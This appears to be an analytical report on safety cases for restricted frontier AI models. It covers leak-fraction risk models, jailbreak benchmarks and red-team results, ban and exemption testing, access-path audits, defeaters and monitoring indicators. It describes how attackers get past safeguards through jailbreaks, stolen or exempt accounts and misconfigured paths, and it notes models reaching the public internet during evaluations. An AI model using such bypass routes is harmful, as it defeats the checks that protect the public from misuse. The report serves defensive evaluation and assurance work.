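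People can also easily overestimate how much extra skill adds to the risk, because a skilled person still has to want to attack, get materials and avoid the police. In Righetti's scenario, AI increases the number of people able to produce a virus about elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold. Respondents in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected an even weaker link, associating a fivefold improvement in laboratory performance with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

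### Adding a leak to the model

The uplift model can be extended to cover unguarded access. The extension here is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are invented. Let λ now stand for the leak fraction, the share of hostile actors who obtain an unguarded configuration despite the access checks. If the people who get in are otherwise similar to those who don't, the model adds a risk of

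(1 − λ) × *Rg* + λ × *Ru*

Suppose *Rg* is 0.1 and *Ru* is 10, in some unit of expected harm per year, and the threshold in the safety case is 0.5.

| Leak fraction | Added risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.20 |
| 4% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1.09 |

A 1% leak doubles the risk, and a leak of about 4% pushes it past the threshold. In general, the risk reaches a threshold *T* when the leak is λ = (*T* − *Rg*)/(*Ru* − *Rg*).

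Such a small leak has a large effect because these safeguards cut the risk a hundredfold. In the earlier example, the safeguards cut the risk only from 600 deaths to 150, so the leak would have to reach one-third to double the risk. A safety case therefore depends more on its access assumptions as the safeguards improve. If the developer made its classifiers ten times better, so that *Rg* fell to 0.01, a 1% leak would still leave a risk of about 0.11, nearly all of it from the leak. Further work on the classifiers could not bring the total below λ × *Ru*, which is 0.1. At that point the developer would do better to spend its money on vetting and account security.

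The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* comes closest to providing published estimates of *Rg* and *Ru* for biology. It surveyed 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028. This rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if developers also kept their weights private and protected models against jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders.

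Subtracting the 0.3% baseline leaves an added risk of 0.95 percentage points without these protections and 0.1 with them. A 1% leak would therefore raise the added risk by less than a tenth, and doubling it would take a leak of about 12%. The real effect might be smaller, because DNA screening would still work after an AI model leaked. However, these figures are differences between medians of very uncertain forecasts, so at most they suggest that a hundredfold gap between guarded and unguarded risk may be too large for biology.

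*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) includes leakage directly in its calculation for hacking. The calculation starts with the harm a model would do if anyone could use it through an API, then scales it down for more restricted kinds of release. The scaling factor depends on how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they get, how fast they can use it and how often the developer fails to detect them. The calculation then adds leakage to the scaled figure.

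One estimate is that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. Trusted access would reduce this to $0.32 billion, or about 0.5% of the public figure. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a benchmark loosely based on a California law, exposure has to stay below about 1.5% of its level under public access. An additional leak equal to 1% of public exposure would therefore use up the margin (0.32 + 0.01 × 67.9 ≈ 1).

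Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their scaling factors are unsourced guesses. They also leave out AI's help to defenders, although almost three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they think defenders' AI is most mature. The dollar figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The 1.5% is more useful as the target they intend it to be, which auditors could compare with measured rates of false approvals and stolen accounts.

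The estimated risk also depends on how long a leak lasts. Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still had to do the work, so they considered a month long enough for the developer to respond. A leak that reached only some novices would raise the risk more slowly, but the developer might not know about it. The developer would also have much less time if it had to stop hackers.

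### Many people with access

Unguarded access is more likely to leak when more people and organisations have it. If each of *N* holders independently has a chance *q* of letting it leak in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

If each of Project Glasswing's 200 or so partners has a 0.5% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is 63%. A 0.5% chance is towards the low end of the plausible range for vetted organisations. If each of 50,000 people, roughly the number who worked on Anthropic's feedback platforms, has a 0.001% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is 39%. Each worker in this example is 500 times less likely to fail than a partner organisation, but there are so many workers that a failure is still quite likely.

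Developers differ in how many users they admit. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the 40 or so organisations that had Mythos Preview with OpenAI's plan to admit hundreds of security teams and thousands of individuals. If each holder has a 0.5% chance of a failure in a year, the chance of at least one failure is 18% with 40 holders and 99% with 1,000. The larger programme isn't necessarily a mistake, since a thief would gain less from OpenAI's less permissive tiers, but OpenAI should assume in its planning that some accounts will fail.

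The risk also accumulates over time. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* makes this point about laboratories that handle potential pandemic viruses, where an accidental infection is unlikely at any one facility in any one year but much more likely across many facilities and years. If each of 200 partners has a 0.5% chance of failure per year, the chance of at least one failure within three years is 95%.

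Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used the same expression to estimate how quickly large groups give away a secret. Using three real scandals, including the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, he estimated rates from about 4 leaks per million people per year to some 60 times that. For 50,000 people, the lowest rate gives about an 18% chance of a leak in the first year, and the highest gives near certainty. The comparison is loose, because whistleblowers have very different motives from somebody who sells a login, but it suggests that the 0.001% (10 per million) used above is not absurdly pessimistic.

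Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds that his original formula holds only while the group's size is constant. Glasswing had about 50 partners for its first two months, which lowers the estimate for its first year from 63% to about 58%.

These percentages measure the chance that somebody fails, not the leak fraction λ, which depends on how many hostile people get in as a result. One thief might use a stolen account alone, or a reseller might open it to anyone who pays.

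### When holders fail together

The formula for *N* holders does not hold when they share a vendor, login system or software setting, because one fault can then affect them all.

Suppose the 50,000 workers each have a 0.001% chance of failing on their own, but also share a platform with a 5% chance each year of a fault that gives all of them an unguarded model. The shared platform raises the chance of at least one failure only from 39% to 42%, but it raises the expected number of people with unguarded access from 0.5 to about 2,500. A developer that reported only the chance of at least one failure would miss most of the problem.

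Shared causes also weaken defences that an attacker has to get through one after another. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates the appeal of such layers with ten safety techniques that each fail a tenth of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion times. But *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience with the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, warns that even a small shared cause can dominate a figure like this. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that something defeats all ten layers at once, the combined chance of failure is also about one in a thousand, ten million times higher than if the failures were independent.

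Access checks and classifiers are separate obstacles for most users, but some users are exempt from the classifiers once they pass the access check. A thief who takes over an exempt user's account therefore gets past both at once. Multiplying the two failure rates to estimate the chance that both fail would make the system look far safer than it is. Monitoring can still catch the thief, unless the setting that turns off the classifiers also turns off the logs, as it did on Anthropic's feedback platforms.

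### Who gets in

So far, λ has covered all hostile actors without distinction, and most people who get unguarded access aren't hostile. If the Discord group that reached Mythos Preview only used it to build simple websites, as its members said, the group added almost nothing to the risk.

Righetti estimates that even with capable AI to help them, only about 0.06 science graduates per million would try to make an epidemic virus in a given year. Among 50,000 randomly chosen graduates, that is about one attempt every 300 years. This is some reassurance about the feedback platforms, but it applies only to people who get access by chance, not to someone who takes a red-teaming job to reach the model. Far more people also have a motive for hacking than for making a virus, because hacking pays.

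Access checks tend to be worst at stopping the attackers with the most resources. A novice may be unable to fake an employer, but a state can set up a real company with real staff. Anterola and colleagues guess that trusted access gives the least skilled criminals 0.1% of the exposure they would have under public access, and states 9%.

An average leak fraction λ can understate the risk when the most dangerous attackers are also the most likely to get unguarded access. In the example with a threshold of 0.5, suppose that 1% of hostile actors are experts. Without safeguards, the experts would cause 2 of the 10 units of harm and the novices the other 8. The safeguards cut both figures a hundredfold. If 0.1% of novices and 30% of experts get unguarded access, the average leak fraction is only 0.4%, and the simple formula gives a risk of 0.14, which is below the threshold. Calculating the two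 groups separately gives 0.70, which is above it. A developer should therefore estimate λ separately for each kind of attacker, even if the estimates are rough.

The harm from a leak to a state depends on how much the model adds to what the state can already do. Anterola and colleagues assume that a model at the level of Mythos Preview gives states hardly any help with hacking, so the most capable attackers account for only about $10 million of their $67.9 billion estimate. In June, Anthropic judged that the later Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were off. If Anthropic is right, an intelligence service could do more damage with one stolen account than hobbyists could with thousands.

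## What evaluations assume about the attacker's access

Estimates of what people could do with a model, with or without safeguards, depend largely on tests in which someone plays the attacker. These testers might have one message or several weeks, and an ordinary account or a version of the model without safeguards. Their results hold for attackers with similar access, and applying them to other attackers requires further argument.

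### One prompt to a closed system

The simplest kind of test gives the attacker a single message. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight models this way for MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They sent the models 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, such as violent crime and indiscriminate weapons, first as written and then disguised with known jailbreak techniques, such as role-play. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

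The attacker in this benchmark controls only the text of the prompt. They can't reply to a refusal, read the model's standing instructions or look at its internals. The benchmark also leaves out images, agents that use tools, poisoned training data and changes to the weights, and it doesn't model account bans or identity checks.

The benchmark therefore provides evidence about a stranger who pastes a well-known jailbreak into one message, but much weaker evidence about a persistent attacker, who can try one technique after another. If each of the 11 techniques in the results worked 18.65% of the time, independently of the others, someone who tried them all would have a 90% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer (1 − 0.8135¹¹). The real chance is probably lower, because a model that resists one technique on a particular request is more likely to resist the next.

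All eight models have public weights, so an attacker with suitable hardware could download one and train away its refusals. The benchmark assumes an attacker with far less access, so its results are more relevant to a company that hosts one of the models and lets customers reach it only through prompts.

A good score can also be misleading. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that a model may refuse because the prompt looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Such a model might do worse against an unfamiliar technique.

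### Days of attack on a guarded product

Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5 show how much a result can change when testers have more time. One outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on the launch version, and the model complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests about hacking. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), testing the same safeguards, developed its own jailbreak for single questions within a few hours.

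Other testers reported similarly mixed results in Anthropic's June system card. 10a Labs tried for about 20 hours to get help with ransomware and failed. Trajectory Labs found a way to exploit a flaw in Firefox, but needed five days to adapt its method to the launch version of the safeguards. If Anthropic had stopped testing after 20 hours, it might have overestimated the safeguards.

The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort. Anthropic estimated that the 100,000 attempts in its public contest took about 1,000 hours, or roughly 36 seconds each. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks heavily, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after the classifiers blocked it. Ordinary API customers can do both, so the contest gave its attackers less access than a criminal could buy. Anthropic acknowledges these limits. Its own automated attacker, which completed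 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, could rewind and had up to 400 turns for each task.

Contestants in the public contest and most of the other outside testers also attacked a stand-in for Fable 5, which was Claude Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. This is a reasonable way to test whether the safeguards break, but it doesn't show what an attacker gains when they do, because the model behind Fable 5's safeguards is much better at hacking than Opus 4.8.

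Together, the tests support the claim that a member of the public with an ordinary account would probably need days of expert work to get serious help with hacking, and might still not get it reliably. The estimate of days is approximate. AISI called its results interim and warned that the time it took does not show how Fable 5's safeguards compare with others, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

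### Tests with the safeguards off

Tests without safeguards measure what the model could do for someone who doesn't face those safeguards, such as an exempt customer or a thief. If the model fails even without safeguards, the developer can make an inability argument. If it succeeds, the result helps estimate the harm from a leak.

Opus 4.8 usually answers the requests that Claude Mythos 5's safeguards block, so comparing its hacking scores with those of Mythos 5 without safeguards gives a rough idea of what an attacker gains by reaching the unguarded model.

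| Task | Mythos 5 without safeguards | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Find a flaw and gain at least some control over a program's memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Write a working exploit for part of Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The gain is small for the first task but enormous for the last, so a developer that tested only the first might conclude that its vetting made little difference.

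Hacking tests involve a second kind of access, the attacker's access to the victim. AISI judged that Mythos 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had gained access to them. It attached the same condition to its April finding about Mythos Preview. Neither result shows that the model could get into such a network from outside, so a safety case that cites them has to cover both who can reach the model and which systems they could already reach with it.

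OpenAI labels at least some of its results by access. It stated that GPT-6 Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, the browser-hacking test, reflected Daybreak Blue access, not the default configuration. The label was useful, but it went out of date when OpenAI tightened the rules for Blue users. A reader who assumes the score reflects current Blue access would overestimate what Blue users can do. A safer label would list which safeguards were on during the test, as well as the access tier.

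### Errors in both directions

A developer that tests only the product with its safeguards on will miss the risk from everyone who is exempt from them. In June, testing only Fable 5 would have given results that were roughly right for the public but badly wrong for Project Glasswing's partners and anyone who stole a partner's account.

The reverse mistake is to give testers more access than attackers have and then treat the result as a measure of the risk from the public. AISI's hardest hacking test shows how this can happen by accident. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes an attack on the simulated network of a fictional research company. The network had strong defences and, unlike AISI's earlier ones, no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra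 succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

In AISI's cyber range test, the models were supposed to start outside the company's protected systems and break into its outward-facing machines first. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, quotes the institute's explanation that a misconfigured router let the models pass as machines inside the network. They could then reach protected services without completing that first stage.

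How much this matters depends on the claim. The test is still good evidence that the new models can defeat a hardened network from a favourable starting position. It is also good evidence that they are better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol, provided Sol's runs had the same fault, because Sol failed despite the extra help. It is weaker evidence that the new models could have broken in from the starting position AISI intended. They might well have done so, since they invented several new techniques during the test, but only a repeat on the corrected network would show this.

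Other conditions of the test also made the attack easier than a real one. The safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation. But Zorz reports AISI's view that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could have improved the results. These errors work in opposite directions and don't necessarily cancel out, so the success rate shouldn't be treated as either an upper or a lower limit on the real risk.

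People quoting such a result can easily forget the safeguards. AISI says its findings don't reflect how the models perform in public deployment. The closest real-world match to the attacker assumed in these tests would be someone with one of OpenAI's most permissive approvals, an insider, or someone who has stolen the weights.

Safeguards can also vary between accounts, since Astra refuses more requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. Testers who have been attacking the model for a week might be flagged too, unless OpenAI exempts them. They would then face stricter refusals than a criminal who had just opened an account, and their results would make the model look safer against that criminal than it is. If the testers were never flagged, their results would make the model look less safe than it is against attackers who would be flagged.

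### Testing bans and identity checks

In all the tests described so far, the testers already have the access they need. Testing the access checks themselves requires testers who start without that access.

In their example safety case for misuse safeguards, Clymer and colleagues propose a separate "ban evaluation" for this. They keep it out of the main test because testers who kept getting banned would spend much of their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks, and the results would vary more by chance.

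The method has four steps:

1. The main team attacks the safeguards without losing its accounts. The developer tells testers whenever it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score.
2. A second team tries to get around the know-your-customer check and obtain new accounts.
3. Experts adjust the second team's result for illegal methods that testers can't use, such as buying stolen identities.
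4. The developer uses the adjusted time as the penalty for each ban in the main test.

In an invented example, the main team gets the dangerous answers after 40 days of work, during which the developer would have banned it eight times. If the second team needs five days to get each new account, the attack takes 80 days. If experts judge that a criminal could buy an account within a day, the total falls to 48 days. The developer can put the result into its uplift model to estimate the risk.

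In this example, the expert adjustment removes 32 of the 40 days that bans had added. The adjustment could also matter a great deal in practice, because the methods testers can't use may be the cheapest. The experts can check their judgement against evidence that is legal to collect, such as resellers' advertised prices and how quickly banned networks reappear.

Clymer and colleagues say that a developer needs to run this evaluation only once for a given set of identity checks, and that existing studies might already contain the answer. This seems too optimistic, because the black market may get better at defeating the checks even if they stay the same. In the same safety case, the main team keeps testing for as long as the model is deployed, and the argument for doing so also applies to bans.

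The team's motivation matters as much as its methods. In the example, the developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them a bonus for success, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. It also gives them whatever a novice attacker would have, including a cash budget. Having an employee casually submit a false application would be a much weaker test.

### Testing exemptions

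The ban evaluation measures how long it takes to get an ordinary account, but not whether an impostor could get an exempt one. A developer could adapt it to test that. The second team would apply to the trusted access programme, posing as an invented company with a website, a work history and a plausible project. The developer would record how many applications succeeded, how much they cost and which safeguards were removed.

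Staff who review applications shouldn't know which ones are false, or they may take more care than usual. The test should also include honest applicants with unusual backgrounds, because a programme could pass easily by rejecting almost everyone. If reviewers turned away all of 30 false applicants, the true approval rate for similar impostors could still be as high as about 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 false applications, all rejected. Even then, a state could probably prepare a better disguise than any used in the test.

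Stolen accounts need a different test, in which testers could use a partner's key, with its agreement, from an unfamiliar machine and behave as a thief might. The developer would measure how long it took to notice the misuse, which is the *d* in *d* + *r* < *h*. Repeating the exercise with several kinds of behaviour would show whether monitoring catches patient thieves as well as conspicuous ones.

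### Checking every access path

Even perfect vetting doesn't help if attackers can reach the model by a route with neither vetting nor active classifiers. Clymer and colleagues include a claim that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones. As evidence, their hypothetical developer says the only difference is how often it patches newly found jailbreaks. This assumes a single deployment, whereas a real developer serves the same model through many routes.

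An access-path audit checks this claim directly. The auditor first lists every path to the model. A record of every key and service that has recently sent requests to the model is a better source for this list than the developer's diagrams, which show only the paths that people remember. If nobody can explain an entry, the auditor can report it as a finding at this stage.

The auditor then sends the same harmless test requests through each path, using the kind of account that people on that path have, and checks that the classifiers block the requests and raise an alert. On paths with exemptions, the auditor also checks that only the classifiers covered by the exemption are off. For example, a biology test request from a customer with a cybersecurity exemption should still trigger the biology classifiers.

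Some differences between paths are deliberate. For example, when Fable 5's classifiers block a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers automatically, but by default this doesn't happen through Anthropic's main API. To tell a design choice from a fault, an auditor needs a written record of what should happen on each path.

Such an audit shows whether a safeguard is present, not how strong it is. On ExploitBench, Fable 5's classifiers took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt, so one short request can't establish that they would catch a long attack. But the audit takes little enough effort to run often. If it runs every week and covers the right path, it should detect a missing classifier within a week.

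Anthropic has published the outline of an audit that used regular test prompts on three platforms and evidently left out the human-feedback platforms. An audit can find faults only on the access paths it includes, so the list of paths deserves as much care as the test requests.

### How much access evaluators need

Outside evaluators can test an argument only as far as their own access allows. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide this access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so the researchers propose three levels and match each to a standard named in the code.

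| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read answers | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see some internals, such as the probabilities of each word | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: see all internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | "More innovative" processes | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

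The match with the code is the researchers' own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. In practice, evaluators often get black-box access for days instead of weeks. AISI and the evaluator Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A short test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability and leaves little time to check whether a surprising result repeats.

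The access levels are useful for deciding whether an evaluator could have tested a particular claim. Suppose a developer argues that someone who stole the model's weights couldn't use the model to make a weapon. The thief could train the model further, so an evaluator needs AL3 access to test that argument properly. For a claim about the public app, AL1 access may be enough if the evaluator has the time and tools of a serious attacker.

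However, the levels don't specify which safeguards are on. Charnock and colleagues count both prompting the ordinary product and prompting a model without refusals or classifiers as black-box access. An evaluation report that describes access only as "black-box" or "AL1" therefore omits which safeguards were on, the most important fact for an argument about misuse. The levels also cover only access to models, so an evaluator with AL3 access might still not be allowed to submit a false application or test a contractor's login.

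More access also makes evaluators a greater security risk. For example, OpenAI's models reached the public internet during outside evaluations with reduced safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage such risks with precautions that other industries already use.

### Which combinations get tested

A developer can find gaps in its testing by setting out each access path and the configurations someone might reach through it. The matrix below does this for a typical evaluation, which combines attacks on the product with its safeguards in place and tests of the model's abilities without them. The choice of what is typical is a judgement based mainly on the tests of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Astra.

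"Yes" means testers use that configuration through that path. "Partly" means they test the same configuration through another path, so they learn what the model can do but not whether the path works as intended. "No" marks combinations that usually shouldn't exist, so testers typically don't look for them.

| Access path | All safeguards on | Some or all classifiers off, refusals on | No classifiers or refusals |
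|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | Yes | No | No |
| API | Yes | No | No |
| Cloud platform | Partly | No | No |
| Operator's product | Partly | No | No |
| Trusted access programme | Partly | Partly | No |
| Contractor platform | Partly | No | No |
| Evaluator access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal use | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Stolen weights | – | Partly | Partly |

Only five of the 27 cells contain a "yes", and three of those are for the evaluators' own access. Eleven contain a "no". Both of Anthropic's known failures on its contractor routes belong in one of the "no" cells, the one for reaching a model with classifiers off through a contractor platform. More attacks on Fable 5 would not have found either failure, however skilled the attackers were.

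For the "partly" cells, Anthropic doesn't have to repeat its Firefox test through every partner's account, because the model's abilities don't depend on whose key is in use. It only needs to confirm that each account has the intended configuration and that only the right people can use it. For most of the "no" cells, the developer can start by sending a harmless request that should be blocked. If the model answers it, there is a combination that the developer assumed in its safety case did not exist.

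## How a safety case should state, test and monitor its access assumptions

When a developer finds an access path that shouldn't exist, it needs to know which safety conclusions are no longer supported. It can find out quickly only if the safety case records each access assumption next to the conclusions that rely on it.

### From assumption to claim

Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of flow chart that Clymer and colleagues recommended for AI in their 2024 framework. Rectangles contain claims, parallelograms contain the reasoning that divides a claim into smaller ones, and circles contain evidence. An oval marked with an A contains an assumption, which the developer deliberately leaves unsupported.

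Marking an assumption makes it visible but no more likely to be true. A developer could put "only vetted partners can use the unguarded model" in an oval and argue rigorously from it, leaving the most doubtful part of the argument without evidence. An assumption can reasonably stay an assumption if it is very unlikely to be false or if little depends on it. Most access assumptions meet neither condition, so they should become claims with their own evidence.

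The 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues includes a step for justifying deployment assumptions, which covers every claim that doesn't depend on how the AI behaves. To support the claim that outsiders won't steal the weights without meaningful help from AI systems, they suggest that outside auditors could attack the developer's security. The claim that companies allowed to fine-tune a model will follow the terms of service is harder to test, because a company can comply for a year and then stop.

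Developers don't always list their assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this point. The developer had acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but left the details to other documents.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses an idea from older safety engineering called the assurance claim point. This is a mark on the diagram that leads to a separate argument about how much confidence a particular step deserves. The paper attaches one to the list of hazards, because an argument that deals with every listed hazard is worth little if the list is incomplete. The same concern applies to the list of access paths in an argument about access.

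Habli and colleagues also require an argument that the system is safe both within and outside its defined operating context. For a restricted model, that argument has to cover what happens when only approved people have it and what happens when somebody else does. Anthropic's February 2026 assessment covered only the first case for its biology classifiers, so it had no estimate for the second when the company found that the classifiers had not covered about 50,000 feedback workers. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety arguments for frontier models are at an early stage, and their paper has no example of a complete one.

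### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim in a safety case might be false or poorly supported. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes".

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. A stolen partner key would rebut the claim that only partners can use a model. Finding that nobody had checked the logs since March would undercut the claim, even if no outsider had ever used the model. Undercutting defeaters are easy to neglect because they can arise before anything bad has happened.

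The developer investigates each defeater and, if they can't refute it, must change the system, weaken the claim or record the remaining risk. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposed method for building safety cases, the finished case also lists the defeaters the developer has answered, so that a reviewer can see which doubts were considered.

Gohar and colleagues want each defeater to have a standard card that records who found it and how, which version of the system it affects, how severe it is, what the developer did about it, what would make the developer review it again, and what risk remains. This would help with access assumptions, because the engineer who knew why a software flag turned off the classifiers may have left by the time somebody asks. Gohar and colleagues derived the card from 46 papers and tried it on two systems, neither of them a frontier AI model, but have not yet tested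 it with users.

Developers are also badly placed to find all the defeaters in their own arguments. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend involving outsiders with the explicit goal of finding flaws in the argument. They also calculated that 95% confidence in the conclusion of a small argument fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, all of which had to be true (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95).

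Few access claims could meet that standard today. If a developer is 90% confident in its vetting and the conclusion fails without it, the developer can't be more than 90% confident in the conclusion, however good the rest of the evidence is. It can avoid this limit by making an argument that doesn't need the vetting to be perfect.

### Live indicators

An access claim in a safety case can become false after it is written, because partners join, staff leave and engineers change settings. Denney and colleagues proposed the first dynamic safety cases, which use operational data to update the argument, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026).

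UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires something similar. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes the standard's safety performance indicators as measurements with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the developer can no longer rely on the claim as it stands. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) attaches indicators to assumptions as well as claims.

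UL 4600 requires developers to supplement lagging indicators, which count past failures, with leading indicators, which give some warning of future ones. For access, the number of confirmed stolen accounts is a lagging indicator, and the share of partners' keys being used from unfamiliar networks is a leading one. A developer that tracked only confirmed thefts would see no problem until someone discovered the first one.

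An indicator can also stop raising alerts because it has broken. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore recommends that a monitor distinguish between an assumption that holds, one that has failed, and one whose status is unknown. Missing or out-of-date evidence counts as unknown. Under this rule, the status of Anthropic's feedback platforms would have been unknown from the first day, because logging was off along with the classifiers.

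A measurement is of little use if nobody has decided what to do about it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots, lists what to specify for each condition a developer monitors:

- the assumption;
- the signal, and how often it updates;
- the threshold that indicates a loss of validity;
- the response and its deadline;
- who has the authority to confirm or resolve the problem.

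*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes how to connect such monitors to a GSN diagram, so that a violated assumption reopens the claims above it. Much of this work concerns robots and vehicles, whose sensors measure physical conditions fairly directly. A login from a new network is much weaker evidence of who is using an account and what they intend, so indicators of access will give more false alarms and miss more violations.

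### One weak claim, rewritten

Safety arguments include claims such as "Only vetted partners can use the unguarded model" without further comment. This claim doesn't specify the model version, the missing safeguards or the period it covers. The word "only" implies that there will be no failures, which no developer could show from experience. The claim also omits the developer's own staff, who nearly always have access too.

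The table rewrites it for an imaginary developer with 200 partner organisations. All the numbers are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | From 1 January to 31 March, the developer expects at most three cases in which an outsider uses model X with its hacking classifiers off. It will end at least 70% of such cases within 24 hours of the first request. |
| Scope | Version 3 of the model, with biology classifiers on; 3,000 named people at 200 partners and 40 named employees; two access paths, the partner API and one internal tool. A separate claim covers states and theft of the weights. |
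| Evidence | No known failure in 100 organisation-years. Reviewers rejected all 300 false applications in a trial. The developer ended 18 of 20 staged key thefts within 24 hours. Daily test requests show that the classifiers are on along every other path. |
| Defeater 1 | Unless an approved employee quietly shares access. This stands, because the staged thefts did not test it. |
| Defeater 2 | Unless an unlisted path leads to the same version. Server records refute this for now, and the developer checks them every week. |
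| Defeater 3 | Unless past failures went unnoticed. This stands, so the estimate assumes that staff noticed only half of them. |
| Indicators | Requests from unlisted keys; share of partner keys in use from unregistered networks; time since the last test alert arrived from each path |
| Triggers | Any request from an unlisted key; more than 1% of partner keys in a week; 24 hours without a test alert |
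| Response | Software blocks an unlisted key at once. If test alerts stop, it turns the classifiers on for that path until someone finds the cause. For unfamiliar networks, a duty officer has one hour to clear or suspend each key. A second confirmed case stops new approvals and reopens the claim. |
| Remaining risk | Some cases will last longer than 24 hours, and a skilled hacker may need less. The risk estimate therefore counts all three cases as full leaks. |

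The limit of three cases comes from the rule of three. If half of all failures go unnoticed, a hundred organisation-years without a known failure is consistent with a rate of up to 6% per organisation per year, or three cases among 200 organisations over three months. The 70% figure comes from the staged thefts, where 18 successes in 20 attempts support a true rate of at least about 72%, with 95% confidence.

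The new claim is less reassuring than the old one, but a reviewer can check it. Someone who thinks the developer notices only a fifth of failures can redo the calculation with that figure and get a limit of seven or eight cases. The developer can also use the result to help set the leak fraction in its risk estimate. If three full leaks would push the risk over the threshold, the developer has to give fewer partners access, restrict what the model will do for them, or show that its checks are better than this evidence suggests.

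The duty officer needs the authority to suspend a partner's key without asking an executive first. Otherwise the officer could miss the one-hour deadline if the executive is asleep.

### How long a developer has to respond

A response prevents harm only if the time to notice misuse plus the time to stop it is shorter than the time the attacker needs (*d* + *r* < *h*). In their 2025 example safety case, Clymer and colleagues give the developer one month to correct a deployment after it identifies a growing risk. They call the month an arbitrary stand-in for a conservative estimate of how long a developer would need. The developer therefore forecasts the risk a month ahead and acts if the forecast crosses the threshold.

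In one simulation of a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that needs a month to respond would have two months to notice the problem. Anthropic learned of the contractors' access to Mythos Preview after two weeks, which would be within that limit. The feedback platforms lacked biology classifiers for 11 months, which would exceed it, although a leak to a limited group should raise the risk more slowly than the simulated jailbreak did.

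The three-month figure comes from example inputs, so another developer would have to run the simulation with its own estimates. It would also have to practise the response before release. Clymer and colleagues recommend such drills, which would also give the developer real measurements of *r*.

Hacking can be far too fast for this schedule. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards in time to stop quick attacks, and they leave the problem to future work. The criminal group that took over a victim's cloud systems did so in about three hours, so if the developer in the rewritten claim took the full 24 hours to respond, it would be about 21 hours late.

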